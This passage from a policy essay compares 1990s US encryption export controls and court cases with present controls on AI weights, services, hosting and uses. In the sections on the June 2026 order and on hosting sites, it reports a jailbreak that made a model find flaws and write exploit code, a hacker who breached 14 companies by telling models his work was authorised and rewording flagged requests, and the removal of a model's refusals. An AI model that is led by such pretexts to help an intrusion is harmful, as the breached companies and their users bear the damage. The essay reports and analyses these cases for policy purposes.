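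Eleven people's memories of events more than 20 years earlier can't settle the question, and several of them had reputations to protect. But their account fits the timing. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. The administration needed other governments to adopt compatible systems, because otherwise American companies would have been selling products with a built-in weakness to customers who could buy elsewhere.

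Industry's argument also depended on the privacy and security arguments. Foreign customers objected to escrow on privacy grounds, because they did not want the US government reading their messages. In May 1997 a group of well-known cryptographers, including Diffie, Rivest and Blaze, reported that a key recovery system on the scale police wanted would be less secure and far more expensive than ordinary encryption. Baker said that privacy groups alone would probably have lost, but that privacy groups and Silicon Valley together usually win. He also complained that nobody had examined the companies' market claims closely. A company could, for example, have kept Turkish customers' keys in Turkey, under the control of Turkish courts.

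The National Research Council's 1996 study had also weakened the government's position. The 1980 study group had worked without security clearances, but 13 of this study's 16 experts had them. The experts still concluded that the benefits of widespread cryptography outweighed the disadvantages, and that the country could debate the subject properly without secret information. They advised the government to experiment with escrow but not to promote it aggressively.

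### Three lawsuits over source code

Source code is the form of a program that people write and read. If it is speech, requiring a licence to publish it is a *prior restraint*, a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken, which American courts rarely allow. Three people sued the US government on this basis.

In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked for permission to export Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* and a disk containing the source code printed in it. The State Department said that he could export the book freely but not the disk. In March 1996 Judge Charles Richey dismissed Karn's lawsuit because the law did not let courts review which items the president put on the weapons list. Richey called Karn's constitutional claims "meritless" and thought politicians should judge how dangerous exporting the disk was. The export rules changed before an appeals court could decide the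 case, so in January 1997 it sent the case back to the lower court. Officials refused permission for the disk again that November.

Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a student at Berkeley he wrote Snuffle, a short program that used a *hash function* to encrypt messages. Hash functions, which produce a kind of fingerprint of a file, were legal to export. Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle without a licence. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code is speech, and that December she held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. By then the administration had moved encryption export controls to the Commerce Department, and she struck down that department's rules in August 1997. Her order protected Bernstein and anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program, but she suspended it two weeks later while the government appealed, according to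 the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for Bernstein. Judge Fletcher wrote that the rules required a licence for scientific expression, gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, she reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. Bernstein had written his code for people to read, and she distinguished it from code meant only for machines. A lawful licensing system would have to decide quickly, allow a prompt appeal to a court, and make the government prove that suppression was necessary.

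On 30 September 1999, the court withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*). They never did, because the government relaxed its rules. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but in October 2003 a judge dismissed the case and told him to return if the government made a "concrete threat" against him.

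Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to publish encryption programs and teach them to classes that included foreign students. In July 1998, Judge Gwin ruled against him in *Junger v. Daley* on the ground that encryption source code was not expressive enough to have constitutional protection. The Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed this ruling in April 2000 and held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects computer source code. It did not decide whether the export rules violated the First Amendment, because the government had just replaced those rules and the lower court first had to consider whether Junger could challenge the new ones.

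The three cases did not produce a final national rule. The Supreme Court did not rule on any of them, and a federal appeals court binds only the lower courts in its region. Karn's case was mainly about whether courts could review the weapons list, and Bernstein's victory on appeal no longer counted as precedent. Only the decision in Junger's case still stood, and it left open how much protection source code should have.

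That omission matters because the government can restrict some speech. In the DVD case a year later, the Second Circuit accepted that computer code was speech but still upheld the injunction against posting DeCSS. People who argue that model weights are speech would therefore have to show more than that the weights deserve protection in principle.

### The rules of 1996 and 2000

While the lawsuits continued, the administration relaxed the export rules in stages. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department. Some staff moved with it, so companies at first saw less change than they had hoped. The table shows the longest keys that ordinary products could use without key recovery.

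| Rules from | Longest key | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40 bits | Approved ciphers |
| December 1996 | 56 bits | One-time government review and a promise to develop key recovery |
| Late 1998 | 56 bits | One-time government review |
| January 2000 | Any length for retail products | One-time government review |

By 1998, customers expected 128-bit keys, which cost no more to use, so raising the export limit to 56 bits satisfied few of them. More than 250 members of the House of Representatives also sponsored a bill that would have removed most of the controls. In September 1999 the administration announced new rules with similar effects. Diffie and Landau note that by acting before Congress did, the administration kept the power to change the rules again without asking Congress.

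From 14 January 2000, companies could sell retail encryption of any strength to private customers in all but seven countries. The government had 30 days to review a product, and if the company heard nothing in that time, it could ship. Companies still needed a licence to sell to most foreign governments, and products for protecting large communication networks did not count as retail. The rules therefore gave ordinary users strong encryption and kept some control over the systems that mattered most to the NSA. That July, the administration dropped the licence requirement for the governments of the European Union and eight other countries, after Europe had loosened its own rules.

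People who published source code for anyone to use without a fee no longer needed an export licence and only had to notify the government when they posted it. The new rule suited *open-source software*, whose code anyone can read and change. Programmers around the world were writing it, and officials had never managed to control it. If Americans exported an operating system without encryption, foreign programmers could easily add it. Diffie and Landau report that few people had complied with the licence requirement for open-source code and that its legal basis was doubtful.

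A notice requires much less of an author than a licence does, and the government still learns what people are publishing, but it cannot stop them. Diffie and Landau thought that even the notice requirement might be unconstitutional, and that it served little purpose because the intelligence agencies presumably watched the web anyway. In 2021 the government dropped the requirement for most published code that uses standard ciphers.

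### What weak encryption cost in 2015

Many websites and programs continued to support export-grade encryption long after the rules changed. In 2015, researchers described two attacks that used it against people whose software could use strong encryption.

The first attack, FREAK, exploited the step in which a browser and a website agree on which kind of encryption to use. An attacker who controlled part of the connection, such as a public wifi network, could change the browser's request to ask for an export-grade RSA key. If the website still supported these keys, it sent one of 512 bits. Browsers should have rejected a key they had not requested, but some had a programming error and accepted it. The attacker could find the key's two prime numbers within hours, then read passwords and other private data. Logjam, the second attack, forced a similar downgrade in the method Diffie and Hellman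 had invented for agreeing on a key.

The old settings were common. In the researchers' scans, more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable to FREAK when it became public, and Logjam affected 8.4% of the million most popular web domains.

Kehl and colleagues call both weaknesses a direct result of the decision to have separate domestic and export grades. That is mostly right, since browser makers would have had little reason to support 512-bit keys without the export rules. But browser makers also made the error that FREAK depended on, and website operators had 15 years to turn the old settings off. The scans counted vulnerable servers, not victims, and an attacker had to be in a position to alter the traffic. The clearest lesson is that weak products created by a rule can stay in use after the rule ends.

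### What the controls achieved

The export rules delayed strong encryption in mass-market products, as their supporters intended. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, say it succeeded for 40 of its 50 years. In 2000 they called the share of the world's communications with any encryption "minuscule". Officials conceded that they could not keep strong encryption from everyone, but they thought slowing its spread was worthwhile.

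The rules worked on large companies because the government could find and punish them, and because they wanted to keep exporting. The rules worked badly on source code, which anyone could copy and people abroad could write themselves. Both results are consistent with what Baker said about the NSA's priorities. If the agency wanted to keep ordinary telephone calls and emails readable, it could tolerate some leakage to enthusiasts.

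Some of the delay would have happened anyway. Diffie and Landau note that encryption is technically difficult to add to communication systems and brings little benefit until nearly everyone uses it. PGP was free and legal in the United States, yet few Americans used it. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how much useful information the remaining delay produced.

The cost to business is also uncertain. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a research group, estimated that existing policy would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. Companies cited such figures to Congress. The government changed the policy in 2000, so nobody could check the forecast. Customers were certainly worse off, since many used 40-bit encryption when a much stronger version existed.

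### Forecasts of harm and what followed

In a classified 1992 report, the FBI warned that unregulated encryption "would establish an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities". Officials repeatedly mentioned terrorists, drug dealers and people who abuse children. Supporters of encryption predicted that it would make online business possible and prevent crimes such as fraud.

The supporters' predictions came true fairly quickly. Online shopping and banking came to rely on encrypted connections, and encryption later protected private data on stolen phones. Other things also helped online business grow, but it is hard to imagine customers sending card numbers over connections anyone could read.

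The harms were slower to appear. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had advised the FBI and publicly supported Clipper, told Jarvis and Martin that encryption was not causing the bureau much trouble in the 1990s. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a senator called for new controls but soon gave up. Diffie and Landau found no evidence that encryption had contributed to the intelligence failures before the attacks.

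US wiretap statistics suggest that encryption caused investigators few problems for more than a decade and then caused more. According to the federal courts' annual reports, judges authorised 3,576 wiretaps in 2013. Investigators reported encryption in 41 of them and could not read the messages in nine. In 2019 they reported it in more than 400 of about 3,200, and could read very few of those. These figures probably understate the change, because investigators have little reason to request a wiretap on a service they know they can't read. The reports also leave out locked phones.

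In between, large companies began to turn on strong encryption by default. Apple and Google announced it for their phones in 2014. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* recounts how the FBI's director, James Comey, then warned that investigators were "going dark", meaning they were losing access to evidence. In 2016 the bureau tried to make Apple unlock an iPhone that had belonged to one of the San Bernardino attackers, but reportedly got into it with help from another company. Technology's Stories quotes Comey's successor, Christopher Wray, as saying in 2018 that he did not believe the problem was impossible to solve. In April 2024, European police chiefs jointly called on governments and companies to act against the spread of end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company running a messaging service from reading the messages.

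Baker told Jarvis and Martin in 2021 that the NSA had been right, and that society was only beginning to see the criminal and terrorist uses of very strong encryption. The wiretap figures support him on the loss of access, but they don't measure how many crimes went unsolved as a result, because police can often use other evidence, such as location records, informants, or messages on a suspect's unlocked phone.

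Governments also found other ways to get information. In 1994 Congress required telephone companies to make wiretaps possible on their networks, although it left customers free to encrypt their own calls. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents describing how the agency collected data through American internet companies and secretly weakened commercial encryption. According to one document, the data collection programme had contributed to more than 77,000 intelligence reports. These methods therefore reduced the amount of intelligence lost to stronger encryption. But weakening commercial products exposed their users to some of the same risks as key escrow, without the public debate that had stopped the Clipper chip.

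## Controls on AI weights, services, hosting and uses

American export rules slowed the spread of encryption sold by large companies but did little to stop people from copying source code. Governments have more places to intervene with AI. They can try to control a model's weights, access to a service, the websites that host files, the timing of a release, or how people use a model. The same four questions apply to each control: can the authority find the people it regulates, can they comply, would anyone notice a breach, and is a substitute available beyond the authority's reach?

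### The 2025 rule on closed weights

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule that added model weights to its export controls for the first time. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a web page by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, explains that the rule covered certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. The rule also limited how many advanced chips companies could send to many countries.

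The rule did not control weights that are freely available to the public, according to Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* adds that the rule excluded closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations.

That threshold was high. The Olmo 3 team trained its largest reasoning model in about 56 days on 1,024 chips. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for such hardware, the whole run took about

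1,024 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (56 × 86,400) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴

operations, or a fiftieth of the threshold. Someone who starts from downloaded weights and pays only for post-training needs much less. The rule therefore singled out companies that build the very largest models and ignored people who alter existing ones.

Because public weights were exempt, a company might need a licence to send a model to one customer abroad, but apparently not to post the same file online for anyone to download. *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, a 2025 Just Security article, traces the exemption partly to the backlash against a vetoed California bill that would have covered open models.

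There is also a practical reason for it, since nobody can recall a public file. But this is a better argument against regulating copies than against regulating the decision to release. Before publication, a single company holds the weights. The authority can find that company, the company can comply, and everyone would notice if it published the weights anyway. An American licence for open releases would fail mainly on the fourth question, because Chinese developers release strong models too.

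Companies had 120 days to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, so the rule was never tested in practice.

### China's draft controls

China has since proposed its own export controls. A draft list published on 16 October 2026 would prohibit or restrict the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The proposed prohibitions include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026).

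China's draft AI export controls would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Exports of open-source technology would get simplified licensing. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be outside the controls.

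A recipe that a Chinese laboratory has already published is exempt, but a new one containing a listed technology might need registration or a licence first. Some registration duties began on the day the draft appeared. Six days later, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). So far the process looks more like the notice that American programmers had to give after 2000 than the licence which that notice replaced. But two quick approvals for well-known companies are little evidence of how officials would treat a model they considered dangerous.

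China's commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. In July, officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models.

Beijing can identify these companies, and they can comply with limits on release until they publish their models. If Beijing did hold back their best models, the answer to the fourth question would also change for everyone else, because Chinese releases are the main substitute that undermines American controls on open weights. The two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September 2026, but nothing in the draft commits China to matching American restrictions.

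### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The first American export control to take effect on an AI model applied to a service. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of organisations doing defensive security work could use it. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the government, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos*.

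At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model or to give access to any foreign person, wherever that person was, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

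David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the technique could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws, something defenders do every day.

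Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that an outside security researcher who read the findings also thought the questions were ones defenders normally ask. If Anthropic is right, this particular jailbreak added almost no risk.

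On 26 June the department let selected American organisations resume using Mythos 5, and let their foreign employees and Anthropic's use it too. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June the department withdrew the order, and both models returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

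Anthropic had also trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what had changed to keep foreigners from using the models. The known changes affected what Fable 5 would do for any user, although the order had concerned who could use it.

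### Whether using a model is an export

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

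The second ground was poorly suited to a worldwide ban. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce often sends companies private letters requiring licences, but that these usually concern particular customers. This letter applied equally to Canadian office workers and Russian intelligence officers.

It was also doubtful that using a model counted as receiving an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users send a question and get an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. Between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department issued three opinions that treated remote use of software as outside export control. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department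 lacked this power.

Commerce could reply that access gives away part of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing models to ordinary programs. Under export law, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's *object code*, the form a computer runs, does not count as an export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is good legally but weaker in practice, since distillation sometimes needs only a small number of a model's answers.

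Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and thought its legal theory at least plausible. He separated three things it might want to control:

- The weights fit export law best. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign staff.
- Some answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to make or use a cyberweapon.
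- Access to the whole model is the hardest to justify. If only certain answers are dangerous, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop them.

On this view, the dispute over Amazon's jailbreak was also about whether the order was lawful. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the order a week later. In the Bernstein case, too, the government changed its rules before the courts settled how far its power went.

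### How well the order worked

The letter was a very effective way to stop a service. The government knew where to send it, and hours later nobody outside Anthropic could use either model. Officials in the 1990s could not have stopped people from using PGP this way.

The order's literal terms required Anthropic to exclude foreigners and keep serving Americans, which it could not do. A company with time to prepare could check customers' identity documents, as banks do every day, so R Street's description of compliance as "completely impossible" is too strong. But users would lose some privacy, and the checks would not stop an American from passing answers to someone abroad.

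Even a company that knows its customers may not recognise misuse, because it can see what a user types but not whether the user has permission. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker with little skill who broke into at least 14 companies using GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. He told the models that his work was authorised. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He then reworded his requests and carried on.

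Substitutes were the order's largest weakness, and several commentators pointed to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call its release "the market's reply" and say the timing was no coincidence. R Street's *Model Panic* also dates the release to 13 June, one day after the order.

Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, records that Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June and released the weights on 16 June. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the same date for the weights. Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 a.m. on 13 June, Beijing time. Z.ai cannot have trained a model in response to news that was a few hours old, and had probably already planned the launch. It could have moved the release of the weights forward by a few days, but no direct evidence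 shows that it did. Its founder did take advantage of the timing, publicly regretting the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models".

The order may have done more lasting damage to trust. Some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. Foreign customers had a related objection to the Clipper chip, which would have given the US government power over a product they relied on. Nobody has yet shown how many customers left American services because of the June order, and Anthropic's quick return probably kept the number down.

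### Hosting sites and companies that run open models

Most people who want an altered open-weight model get it from a website, so governments could also pressure the sites that host these models. Hugging Face removed one altered version of GLM-5.3, which shows that a site can act when it wants to. But similar versions stayed up, and removing one copy of many does little to restrict access.

Screening uploads more systematically would be difficult. A site can compute a fingerprint of a banned file and reject exact copies, but changing one weight or converting the file to another format produces a new fingerprint. Someone has to run an unfamiliar model to find out whether it still refuses harmful requests. That takes a lot of computing power for the largest models, and Hugging Face hosted thousands of altered models in July 2026.

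The size of AI weights makes them easier to regulate, however. PGP's source code fit in a book from MIT Press, whereas the weights of GLM-5.2 fill 1.51 terabytes and would take about 34 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. Compressed versions are smaller, but a site distributing them to thousands of people still needs a lot of storage and bandwidth, which somebody has to pay for.

Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies instead of downloading them. Willison found nine companies offering GLM-5.2 through a single online marketplace, nearly all charging $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. These companies have customers and bank accounts, and they can put filters around the model just as Anthropic does. A rule requiring them to do so would do well on the first three questions. It would miss the smaller group of people who rent chips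 and run their own copies, which includes the most determined users.

### Delaying a release

An open-weight developer has the most control over a model just before it publishes the weights. Z.ai used its two-week delay of GLM-5.3's weights to work on safeguards and give security partners early access. Axios reported that Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects' code for flaws.

Finding and fixing flaws in other people's software was a better use of those two weeks than working on the model's own safeguards, because software fixes last whatever happens to the model, while the safeguards help only where people leave them in place. Two weeks is enough time to warn a few important projects, but far too little for ordinary organisations to install the fixes.

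A government could require a longer delay. It would know which company it was regulating, the company could easily comply, and publishing early would be impossible to hide. The United States has so far chosen a voluntary version. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to some advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. According to R Street, the administration had planned a 90-day review but shortened it after companies complained that it would slow them down in the competition with China, and the final order ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter.

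Just Security's 2025 article proposes a more selective approach. Developers would assess each model's risk under independent oversight and release most models openly. Only vetted researchers would get access to a model that could help design biological weapons. This avoids sorting people by nationality and would also reduce domestic misuse, which export controls don't address. The approach depends on assessors testing the model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

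### Bans on uses and limits on buyers

Other rules restrict how people use the technology rather than the technology itself. An EU ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It is part of the AI Act, which allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's turnover.

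An app that sells fake nudes has to advertise, take payments and usually go through an app store, so regulators can find it. They will have much more trouble finding a person who adapts an open image model at home. The ban should still reduce harm, because many people who would use such an app would not learn to adapt a model.

UK law goes further on child sexual abuse material by making the AI tool itself illegal. In February 2025, the Home Office proposed up to five years in prison for possessing, creating or distributing an AI tool designed to generate such material, and up to three years for possessing a manual that teaches people to use AI for child abuse. Police may not know what is on a private computer, but if they find such a tool or manual, they need not prove that its owner has produced an image. The tool's purpose distinguishes it from the general image models and training methods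 used to build it.

In a report of 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They are concerned about the security of the companies that use these models.

Contractors are easy to find and have a strong reason to obey, but a company could secretly run a banned model on its own machines, so the government would need audits or signed declarations. A contractor will give up a cheap Chinese model more readily if it can download an American one of similar quality, and the chairs also want the country to build better open models. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a much broader bill in 2025 that would have banned both exporting AI models to China and importing them from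 it, including open models. Under that bill, officials would again have had to chase files that anyone can copy.

### Whether any of these rules reaches a recipe

| Rule or proposal | Target | Does it cover a written alignment recipe? |
|---|---|---|
| US rule of January 2025 | Weights of the largest closed models | No |
| US order of June 2026 | Two named models and access to them | No |
| China's draft of October 2026 | 23 AI technologies | Possibly, until the recipe is public |
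| Removal by a hosting site | A file on that site | Only if the site removes documents and datasets too |
| EU ban of December 2026 | Apps that make fake nudes or abuse images | No |
| UK offences | Tools and manuals made for child abuse | Only if someone wrote it for that purpose |
| House chairs' proposal | Chinese models in federal work and infrastructure | No |

It is legal almost everywhere to publish an ordinary recipe for training a model to refuse requests or be honest. While the June 2026 order was in force, anyone abroad could still read and copy Anthropic's constitution.

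American export law could cover some unpublished recipes. Mayer Brown notes that the export statute defines technology to include information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item. If the Commerce Department put a model on its control list, a private document explaining how to train it might count as technology. The regulations exempt published material, so a researcher could need a licence to email the document to one foreign colleague but not to post it publicly. That would encourage people to publish the material officials most wanted to keep private. To prevent this, the government would have to require permission to publish, which would raise the constitutional problem its own lawyers identified in 1978.

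### The argument from free speech

Most of a recipe is plainly speech under American law, because a charter, a set of example answers and a paper explaining them are all text that people write for others to read. The training code is almost as clearly speech, because the Sixth Circuit's decision in Junger v. Daley still protects source code.

Programs that give a model thousands of hacking exercises and score its attempts are a harder case. They are source code, but they are useful mainly when run. In the DVD case, the Second Circuit upheld the ban on posting DeCSS because the ban targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A government could defend a restriction on the most dangerous training tasks in the same way.

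People who want to extend the protection to weights can argue that publishing a file of numbers is a normal way for scientists to communicate, because others learn from the file. Researchers found the pattern behind refusals by studying the internal activity of open models, and no written description could have replaced the weights. A licence requirement for publishing them would be a prior restraint, whatever form the information takes. The lawsuit over the June order includes a related claim that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some economic sanctions.

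The case against treating weights as speech is stronger, at least when the claim is a general right to publish them. Training sets weights automatically, and no one can read them to learn what the developer thinks. In this respect they resemble object code more than source code, and Judge Fletcher's opinion in favor of Bernstein relied on the fact that people could read his program. The research argument is a good reason to let scientists study weights, but it does not make weights speech, since people also study engines and viruses, which are not speech. Even if a court gave weights some protection, the DVD case suggests that it could uphold a rule directed at what a model does when it runs.

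No American court has decided whether the law treats model weights differently from papers about training methods, and the argument that it does has no direct force in China or Europe. If American courts accept the distinction, the US government could restrict a dangerous model's weights, while the paper explaining how its developer taught it to refuse harmful requests could still be published freely.

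### Two readings of the encryption comparison

Many people expect controls on AI to fail as encryption controls did. R Street compares open-weight models to open-source cryptography and argues that a government can restrict a particular model but not its capabilities. Its main evidence concerns Mythos, the first version of which Anthropic limited to selected organisations in April 2026. Within weeks, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, reported comparable results on the same software using older open models that worked in parallel. This is good evidence that clever use of weak models can replace a strong one for some tasks. However, the results do not fully match those of Mythos, because a firm that knows a program contains serious flaws has an easier job than one that must decide where to look.

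Uren calls the effort to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and thinks governments should prepare for a world where anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 at home. Most organisations will need stronger defences in any case. But he overlooks the value of delay. The export rules of the 1990s did achieve delay, and in AI it would give defenders time to repair software.

People who think AI differs from cryptography point first to computing power. In the 1990s a cipher ran on any personal computer, and a good mathematician could invent one with pencil and paper, whereas training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips. R Street opposes controls on models, but its claim that export controls only work where there are physical chokepoints is the best argument for controls on chips. Chips have serial numbers and have to be kept in buildings that inspectors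 can visit.

The evidence on chip controls is disputed. Graylin and Rosenwasser call them a cautionary tale because Chinese models came closer to American ones during three years of tightening restrictions. They also note that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. The second figure measures popularity, and a model can become popular because it is cheap. AsiaOne's report on the Chinese draft says instead that the controls have so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, while Chinese companies find ways around them. Both views could be true, since a policy can slow a rival that is still catching up. Nobody can observe how fast China would have advanced without the controls.

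The other difference is that encryption usually ran on the user's own machine, while the strongest AI models are hosted on computers that belong to a few companies. The June order showed that a government can switch such a model off. But doing so achieves little if the feared ability is available elsewhere, as Anthropic says it was.

The encryption precedent fits released weights and published methods, which people can copy without telling anyone. It fits poorly with training new frontier models or running AI services, which depend on a few large companies that need chips, buildings and paying customers.

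Alignment recipes are on the encryption side of that line, and the scarcity of chips changes this very little. The charter training for the smaller Apertus model took 256 chip-hours, and Anthropic's researchers used about 2,200 chip-hours to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. Anyone with a few thousand dollars can rent that much computing power, and a control designed to catch runs of 10²⁶ operations would not detect either one.
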